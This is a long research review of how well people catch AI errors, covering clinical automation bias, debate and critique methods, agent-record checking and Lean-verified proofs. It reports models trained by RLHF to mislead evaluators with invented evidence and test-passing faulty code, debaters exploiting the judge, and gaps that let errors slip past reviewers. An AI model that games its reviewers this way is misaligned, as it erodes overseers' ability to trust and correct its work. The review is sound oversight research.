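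The trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. It cannot show whether the course helped, since everyone had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot separate the harm done by the errors from the loss of good advice. A physician who recognised and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the good advice that the comparison group had for the same three cases, and this may account for some of the 14 points.

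### A machine that fails gradually

In these experiments, the machine's error rate stayed the same or alternated between two levels. A real system can also get worse, for example when a hospital buys new scanners whose images differ from those in the training data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice such a decline.

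Forty-eight participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. An AI system also classified each one. The researchers told the participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, a figure based on a published system, but they had edited its answers so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

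Participants' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent in the first block to about 58 per cent in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants detected about 58 per cent of the AI's errors there, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the three later blocks, participants with the AI were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than participants without it, so they overrode some of its errors and adopted others.

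Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about the same amount and started falling earlier.

Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, but their confidence in those answers did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 per cent accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

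That reaction was reasonable at first. Suppose a physician is right 75 per cent of the time, believes the AI is right 96 per cent of the time, and makes errors independently of it. She should expect to disagree with it about 27 per cent of the time, and to be wrong in 89 per cent of those disagreements. So on any single recording, it is usually sensible for her to defer to the AI.

The number of disagreements could warn this physician that the AI was not working as advertised, but only if she kept count. In the last block she would contradict the AI on seven or eight recordings out of ten, and an AI that worked as advertised would produce seven or more disagreements less than 1 per cent of the time. Each trial ended with her own answer and ratings, so she never learned whether she or the AI had been right.

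Reviewers may miss an AI's errors even when they learn the outcomes. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI classified fictitious patients as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. In one, the treatment worked equally well in both groups, but doctors who saw the results judged it more effective in the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the other, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not recognise that it was useless. They did no better than laypeople in an earlier study.

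Schlicker and colleagues point out that hospitals and developers can monitor patterns across many cases, while a physician under time pressure sees one patient at a time. If physicians record their own answer before they see the AI's, a simple program could raise an alarm when the rate of disagreement jumps. The hospital would then need to investigate whether the physicians or the AI had got worse, because the disagreement rate alone would not show which.

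### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

The best-known remedy for automation bias is to require people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. The idea is that someone who has already examined the evidence will use the AI's answer to update her view instead of starting from it.

Over all four blocks of the heart-sound study, participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer were no more accurate in the end than those who saw it first. In the last block they got 52 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for the others. That gap could be chance, because each group had only 24 people. The spread of their scores gives a 95 per cent interval from about 2 points in favour of answering first to about 27 points against. Still, the results show no sign of the benefit Schlicker and colleagues had predicted.

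*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, appears to report the opposite. It describes a study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first became more likely to defer to it. The article concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on their thinking for themselves first.

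In the preprint of that study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 laypeople tried to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles, and 153 primary care physicians tried to name the disease in photographs of various skin conditions. Each participant saw 12 images, and the AI was right about roughly ten of them. Half the participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion, and could revise their answer. The other half answered with the suggestion in view, then reconsidered after it had disappeared.

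For both laypeople and physicians, final accuracy was practically the same whether they answered before or after seeing the AI's opinion. In the trial of physicians working with a GPT-4 chatbot, those who answered first also scored no higher than those who saw the AI's opinion first. The two studies therefore largely agree that answering first brings no overall gain in accuracy, the outcome that matters most to patients.

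Deference did change with the order. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if she was right only on images the AI also got right. Among physicians who received written explanations from a language model, seeing the AI's answer first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons.

- The study divided its 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and type of explanation, or about 19 physicians each. Nineteen percentage points is then a difference of about four people, and it was the largest difference among the four types of explanation. For laypeople the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment.
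- The measure confuses deference with lack of skill. Without AI, the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5 per cent of the time. A physician with that accuracy who ignored the AI completely would miss both of two images that it got wrong about 78 per cent of the time, and would then count as deferential.

The physicians' low starting accuracy also weakens the Columbia article's interpretation that they were resilient to wrong AI suggestions. The suggestions hardly affected them, but they had few correct answers to lose. Medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did, which suggests that experience made some difference.

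Xu and colleagues nevertheless report that seeing the AI's answer first led to worse results on the images it got wrong. Overall accuracy could still be equal because the AI was right about most images, so deferring to it usually gave the right answer. The heart-sound AI was wrong about half the time over the whole experiment, so independent thinking had far more chance to improve accuracy. Several differences between the studies could explain why it did not.

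The heart-sound participants had only two options, so anyone who doubted their own answer could only switch to the AI's. Because they answered first, they could see every disagreement, and they had been told that the AI was 96 per cent accurate. The more often it was wrong, the more often it contradicted them, and the less they trusted their own judgement. Skin-study participants who saw the AI's suggestion first also got a second look without it on the screen, which may have helped them recover, whereas those in the heart-sound study gave only one final answer.

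These explanations are guesses until someone tests them by varying one factor at a time. An experiment could tell half the participants that the AI is 96 per cent accurate and tell the rest nothing. Whatever the result, answering before seeing the AI's answer has other uses. It produces the independent record that a hospital needs to detect a failing system, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that it may preserve diagnostic skill, though it takes more time per case.

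### Explanations and warnings

Explanations made the laypeople in the skin study less able to see where the AI's reasoning went wrong. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw the AI's suggestion.

| What came with the suggestion | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

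The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy still rose, because the AI was right about ten of every twelve images. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58 per cent of the time. So a feature can raise overall accuracy while making people worse at catching errors, and a developer who tests only overall accuracy will not notice the decline.

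In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations did little to protect clinicians from deliberately biased AI predictions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased predictions reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 per cent without explanations and 63.9 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Warnings about particular answers have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reported a follow-up trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations, and a numerical rating and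 traffic light for each recommendation. This second group's reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the errors lowered scores as much as in the 2025 trial, the nudges recovered roughly half of the loss.

The traffic light was more than a nudge, however, because it showed physicians which recommendations had received low average ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians' scores may have risen because they became more careful in general or because they learned where to look, and the trial does not show which. If most of the improvement came from knowing where to look, the result is evidence for adding a second automated check that flags doubtful recommendations for a person to review.

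Planted errors are also easier for such a check to catch than natural ones. A model that did not produce the altered advice has no particular tendency to agree with it. But when ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and show a green light, which could make the physician trust the advice more than before.

Many systems show the AI's own confidence, which directs people's attention to the doubtful answers. The fact-checkers Agarwal and colleagues studied spent less time on statements the AI was confident about. This saves effort if confident errors are rare, but it makes those errors the least likely to be caught.

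### Planted errors and changes of task

Firms can plant errors in routine work to test reviewers as well as to set their pay. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), by a writer on AI governance, proposes that executives plant known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and use the results to decide when the machine must defer. This would at least measure the reviewers' detection rate, which a firm otherwise has to assume. If the firm also plants outputs it knows are sound, it can measure the false-alarm rate too.

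The best evidence on whether planted errors also make reviewers more alert comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of luggage. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) reported that people miss a much larger share of targets when only 1 or 2 per cent of pictures contain one than when half do. Several attempts to correct this failed, but brief retraining with frequent targets and immediate feedback worked. People then kept up their performance for a while after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped.

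Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets are rare, people become less willing to report one, but no worse at telling pictures that contain a target from pictures that don't. This kind of retraining should therefore increase false alarms as well as detections. That is worthwhile when searching suitcases for weapons, but may not be for a reviewer who redoes everything she flags.

Changing the task can restore attention too. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy used the flight simulator again. After people had spent 40 minutes with the automatic engine system and were missing many of its failures, the researchers had them do the engine task themselves for ten minutes. When the automatic system took over again, these people caught significantly more of its failures than people who had not taken a turn.

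Of these experiments, this one is the closest to rotating reviewers, but it rotates the work instead of the people. A firm could copy it by having each reviewer do some cases from scratch every day, which would also give her the practice she needs according to the models of fading skill. Replacing a tired reviewer with a fresh one might help with fatigue, but the new reviewer would be overseeing the same consistent machine and would have the same reasons not to check it.

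### Correcting what was already right

An intervention that makes reviewers more suspicious can also make them reject more correct answers. The nudge trial scored all six cases together, so its 7.6-point result already reflects any sound advice that physicians wrongly rejected. But half the advice in that trial was wrong, so suspicion was far more useful there than it would be with an AI that is nearly always right.

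The heart-sound participants made needless corrections even without a warning. In the first block, the AI classified nine out of ten recordings correctly and the participants 81 per cent. They must have overturned about 10 per cent of its correct answers if none of them caught its one error, and about 21 per cent if all of them did. The same people overruled the AI too often when it was accurate and, about half an hour later, too seldom when it was broken. A general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would have improved results in one block and worsened them in another.

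Reviewers may make needless corrections because they dislike AI. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when they were labelled as written by ChatGPT rather than by a human. Yet the students rated the questions that AI had actually written as more relevant than those written by a human medical educator, so the label itself lowered their ratings. The effect was slight, with all average ratings between 5.4 and 6.0 out of 7, and the students did not have to correct the questions.

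Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether teachers correct a mark differently when told that it came from an AI. They showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. A list stated which of the five answers were correct, so the proper mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made the 5 too lenient. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the proper one.

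| Error in the mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when the marks were labelled as an AI's than when they were labelled as a colleague's. General distrust of AI marks would have led them to correct the AI's more. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the remaining error was 22 per cent larger under the AI label, or about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

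Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it cannot show whether the AI label makes teachers more likely to change correct marks. Each teacher also judged only one exercise, so the results reflect a first reaction, not a habit formed over months of marking.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the result for harsh marks mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. Their data make this doubtful, since teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both situations. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit the mark.

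Seeing a mark influenced teachers more than whether it was labelled as a person's or a machine's. A mark that was three points off pulled their own marks towards it under either label. Even when they believed a colleague had given it, and had the list of right and wrong answers in front of them, their marks were on average well over a point from the correct one.

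## Experiments on judging answers the checker could not produce

Unlike the Greek teachers, someone checking AI answers to problems at the limit of what AI can do has no list of correct answers, and she often could not have produced the answer herself. She can then only accept or reject what the AI gives her, and the value of her check depends on how well she recognises a wrong answer to a question she cannot solve.

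### When judging is easier than producing

Factoring 8,051 by hand means trying one prime after another until the twenty-third, 83, divides it. Someone given the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with one multiplication, which takes no insight and catches any mistake.

A program is easier to judge when its tests cover everything it should do. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 Python programmers an agent whose code sometimes passed every supplied test but broke a requirement. The programmers knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. When they failed, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The six beginners found and fixed 17 per cent of the defects they faced and the seven advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups are small. Judging what the tests don't cover seems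 to take much the same skill as writing the program.

Long arguments are harder still. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is wrong. A checker who reads every step may not recognise the flaw, but if someone tells her that step 73 divides by a quantity that could be zero, she can confirm the problem in a minute. Software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, but most arguments exist only in ordinary prose. For those, researchers have mostly tried to get a machine to find the flaw, so that the person only has to confirm it.

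### Sandwiching

To test such aids, researchers need questions that the checkers cannot answer but somebody else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than non-experts in a subject but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help. Researchers then use the experts or an answer key to measure how often they succeeded. The non-experts stand in for people who will have to supervise systems more capable than any expert.

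Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered four-option questions with the help of a chatbot from Anthropic. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. Another had five minutes to answer each question about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
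|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

This is complementarity, but the experiment was very small. Each group had five people, and Bowman and colleagues dropped from each a participant who outscored the model without help. Like the fact-checkers, the participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. When the exam group's combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was still wrong 19 per cent of the time.

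*Confirmation bias* reanalysed the conversations and suggested that participants may have done little judging. On the exam questions, they were less often right after a longer exchange with the model. They may have kept the answers they knew and accepted the model's answers for the rest. A hypothetical participant who knows 43 per cent of the answers and guesses the rest from four options would score 57 per cent alone. If she instead accepted the model's answer whenever she didn't know, and it was right 57 per cent of the time (its score with plain prompting), she would score about 76 per cent without evaluating any answers. Bowman's participants scored almost the same. The link with longer exchanges is weak evidence by itself, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations. But if this explanation is right, the benefit will disappear once the model knows everything its supervisors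 know.

The same paper reports an experiment with questions chosen so that people would know few of the answers. In it, 192 people answered two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, and could question GPT-3.5 about them. They were right 55 per cent of the time before they consulted the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have scored 75 per cent by accepting its direct answer every time.

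### Splitting an answer into checkable parts

One way to help such a checker is to replace a question she cannot answer with several that she can look up. *Confirmation bias* tested this with 106 freelancers, who each researched 48 questions online and spent about 20 minutes on each question. They all saw GPT-4's answers and reasoning, and 75 per cent of the answers were right. Half the freelancers also saw smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meanings of two verbs.

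The freelancers with the smaller questions were right 73 per cent of the time, and the others 74 per cent. After twenty minutes of paid research, neither group did better than they would have by accepting every answer GPT-4 gave. The research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

For each wrong answer, subject experts thought that at least one of the smaller questions on the list would probably lead a non-expert towards the truth, but often fewer than half would. A non-expert may not be able to tell which ones matter. Answering all the smaller questions also did not settle the original one, so someone could confirm every item on the list and still accept a wrong answer. The experiment leaves open whether people would do better with parts that together settle the question, as the steps of a proof do.

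### Critiques written by a model

A critique names a particular flaw, which the reviewer can then confirm or dismiss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). The models' critiques won 63 per cent of comparisons with human reviewers' critiques on code containing mistakes that a language model had made naturally. The models also caught more bugs than the paid reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless.

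However, the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers working with a critic reported fewer of these false alarms than the critic alone and caught about as many real bugs. Reducing false alarms helps most when someone rewrites everything that gets flagged.

These results are from 2024, and both the code and the critics have improved since. It is unclear which will improve faster. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write better critiques but also produce answers that are harder to critique. It also cites *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which AI systems competed against each other in four oversight games. In every game, the overseer succeeded less often as the system it oversaw grew stronger. No people took part, so these results apply only to AI overseers.

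### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The model defending the wrong answer faces an opponent with an incentive to expose the weak step, and the judge only has to assess the disputed point. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. It also assumes, as *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* notes, that both models are trying to win, since two models that secretly cooperated could agree to hide a flaw.

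*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, which had mixed results. Short debates in 2022 did not help judges. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges more than advice from a single model did when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without such a text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

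Carro and colleagues then tested debate on 507 people, using ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for one of the two statements whether or not that statement was true. The table covers the groups who answered the same question before and after.

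| What participants did | Right before | Right after the debate or advice | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41% | 58% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51% | 49% | – |

The rise from 41 to 58 per cent was statistically significant, but it exaggerates the benefit of debate. With two options, guessing gives 50 per cent, so a debate that only confused this group into guessing would have raised its score. The two groups that began near 50 per cent gained less, and neither gain was significant on its own. When all three groups are pooled, using the sizes implied by their percentages, the score of about 320 people rose from 48 to 59 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that debate helps modestly. The evidence that it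 works better than a single adviser is weaker, because the final scores of 58 and 49 per cent come from about 90 and 80 people, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

The comparison also favours debate because the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, whereas a real assistant gives its best answer. Carro and colleagues put the same questions to five commercial models, which answered 85 to 93 per cent of them correctly before seeing any debate. Someone who only wanted correct answers would have done better to ask one of those models. Debate is meant for cases where people have reason to distrust a model's answers or where the model is uncertain, and an experiment on questions that models answer easily cannot show how well debate works in those cases.

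Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges in that analysis, so a supervisor could accept confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks. Combining the separate votes of small groups, weighted by confidence, gave the right answer 65 per cent of the time, and discussion with other people did not improve accuracy.

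### Training that makes errors more persuasive

The wrong answers discussed so far have been ordinary mistakes, but training can also select for mistakes that people miss. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get high scores from the reward model. If raters cannot tell a right answer from one that only looks right, both get the same reward.

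In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on two small models. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with Python experience judged programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they approved wrong outputs.

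| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions; model of people's judgements on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions; model of people's general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming; passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models were hardly more accurate than before, so the training had mainly made their mistakes look more convincing. They defended wrong answers with invented or selective evidence and no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs had more tangled code, which led the students to rely on running tests. These programs could pass every one of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas faulty programs from before the training typically failed the first. If the students' false-alarm rate stayed the same, the filter formula implies that the factor by which their approval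 raised the odds of a program being correct fell by about 38 per cent.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in the code behind these results. The training software cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories, so it could reward only how convincing an answer sounded. In the programming task, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

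They corrected the set-up for one of the three cases, general chatbot preferences. With a newer model and the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, it learned little, though its accuracy did not fall. Wen and colleagues defended leaving out information as realistic, because human raters often cannot check long sources.

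Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests on people. Wen's evaluators had the stories and still approved far more of the trained models' wrong answers. The figures are therefore still good evidence that people miss more errors when training has rewarded answers for sounding right, though they are poor evidence of how often normal training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some independent support for the effect. It found that training on ratings raised the share of answers with top marks to more than 80 per cent and, on a benchmark about selling products, increased all four kinds of misleading language it counted, including unverified claims. It did not measure whether people caught the errors.

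The surest remedy is to reward correct answers instead of approved ones. Models misled evaluators far less often when Wen and colleagues did this, but the method requires knowing which answers are correct. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write faulty programs, but it did little better than guessing on the models in their study. Debate may also help. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced the exploitation of flawed rewards, compared with standard training on AI feedback. But in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

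### Finding the error in an agent's record

An AI agent's answer usually comes with a record of the steps it took, which might let a person check work she did not do. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its actions alongside screenshots and summaries.

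In one study, the participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. Six times, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right figure.

Another study compared three ways to summarise a finished record. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 per cent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of the answer's requirements plus a list of the agent's assumptions. With the checklist and list, they took almost nine minutes per task instead of six and a half. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained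 that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still carry out one step badly.

The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the relevant places in the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers from an agent running on GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary record. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had about five minutes per answer. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

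| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers detected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when detecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught no more errors with the new interface. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People found errors faster, but when they missed one, they were more confident in their judgment. The checklist may have misled them. The researchers had filled it in by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. The study had so few participants that the differences in accuracy and time could be due to chance,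 and the rise in misplaced confidence is barely statistically significant.

A clearer display can help people find information in an agent's record. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered 93 per cent of such lookup questions correctly with a new interface, compared with 80 per cent with an existing one. The questions did not test whether they would notice a mistake nobody had asked about.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether the text matched the screenshots, and missed errors elsewhere. One participant said she could check individual facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. When participants in the first study asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, the agent usually went wrong by failing to scroll down to the appetiser section, so the recipes it missed did not appear in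 its record.

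## Cases from mathematics, where a computer can check the proof

A formal proof includes every step of the argument, whereas the employees who judged a web agent's answers could not see what its record left out. The proof's author writes the steps in a language that a program can read, and the program checks that each one follows from those before it. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see what people still contribute when they don't have to find flawed steps by reading.

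### What Lean checks

Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language and proof checker that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its core, called the kernel, is a small program that tests each step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules. The test is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and regardless of how many earlier attempts failed.

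Mathlib, the shared library that Lean proofs build on, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Formal proofs used to be rare because people had to write them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took roughly 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days by translating the known proof into 13 million lines of Lean.

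The kernel that checks a proof is itself software, and Lean has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. People guard against this by running the same proof through several kernels that different programmers wrote in different languages. These kernels correspond to the panel of judges in the theory of repeated checks. They are arguably more independent than reviewers who trained together, although they all apply the same logic.

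### What Lean leaves to people

A valid proof is only useful if it proves the right theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, shows how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard writes this in a few lines of Lean that compile and look right at first glance. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean statement is false.

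That slip would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous. Suppose an author means to cover every n above 2 but types conditions that no number can meet, such as n greater than 3 and less than 3. The theorem then covers no cases, and Lean would accept a one-line proof of it. Since a failed proof usually exposes a statement that claims too much, a person reading a formal statement should look hardest for conditions that exclude cases mathematicians care about.

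The time that reading takes varies enormously. Anyone who knows Lean can spot the error in Buzzard's example in seconds. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because the library lacks some of the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions behind the theorem's statement fill about 5,600 lines. When Buzzard wrote, he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that they are right, presumably because a wrong definition would tend to make the theorem false. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove.

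People also have to check the axioms, the statements a proof takes for granted. An author can add new ones, even the theorem itself. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, lists this among the cheats to rule out before trusting a collection of Lean code. Lean can print every axiom a theorem depends on, so the check is quick, but a person has to know which axioms are acceptable.

Lean code does not always cover the main result of the paper it accompanies, though a reader may assume it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, with Lean code for about 290 theorems. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper.

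*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The analysis showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. So when the theorem checked in Lean matches the published one, a successful check establishes the theorem, but not that the published argument for it is sound.

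### People as the filter

Much research mathematics is not in Lean yet, so an AI system confined to Lean has few known results to build on. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason for letting Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, write ordinary prose and having mathematicians grade the results. In December 2025 they gave Aletheia 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. It checked its own answers and returned those it rated potentially correct.

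| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 |
| Answers that passed its own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Logically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, full or partial | 5 |

People graded the answers in two rounds. In the first, mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant field worked quickly and narrowed the answers to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined those closely and consulted outside experts. Since 63 answers turned out to be logically correct, the first round must have set aside at least 36 correct ones, probably because those answers addressed the wrong question.

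This was a filter in the sense of the earlier formula, and only 6.5 per cent of the answers people graded were good. A grader who wrongly passed 7 per cent of the other 187 would have approved as many bad answers as there were good ones. Aletheia's own check had passed 137 answers with fundamental flaws, so at that date its output needed human grading before publication.

Lean could have caught those 137 failures if somebody had translated the answers into its formal language. It would have accepted the other 50 if the formal statements repeated Aletheia's misreadings. Removing the 137 would have raised the share of good answers from 6.5 per cent to about 21 per cent, and people would still have had to find the misread problems among those left. In most of the 50 cases, Aletheia had taken a technical term in a valid sense that Erdős did not intend. In others, the database contained a copying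 error or Erdős himself had misstated the problem. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a non-trivial question exactly as it appears in one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that he could not have meant it that way.

The slowest work was finding out whether someone had already solved the problem. Of the 13 good answers, five pointed to solutions in the literature and three rediscovered published solutions. Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but further searching cut this to five, none of which they thought was enough for a research paper by itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) later put the number of new solutions at four. So even careful specialists counted several answers as new that were not.

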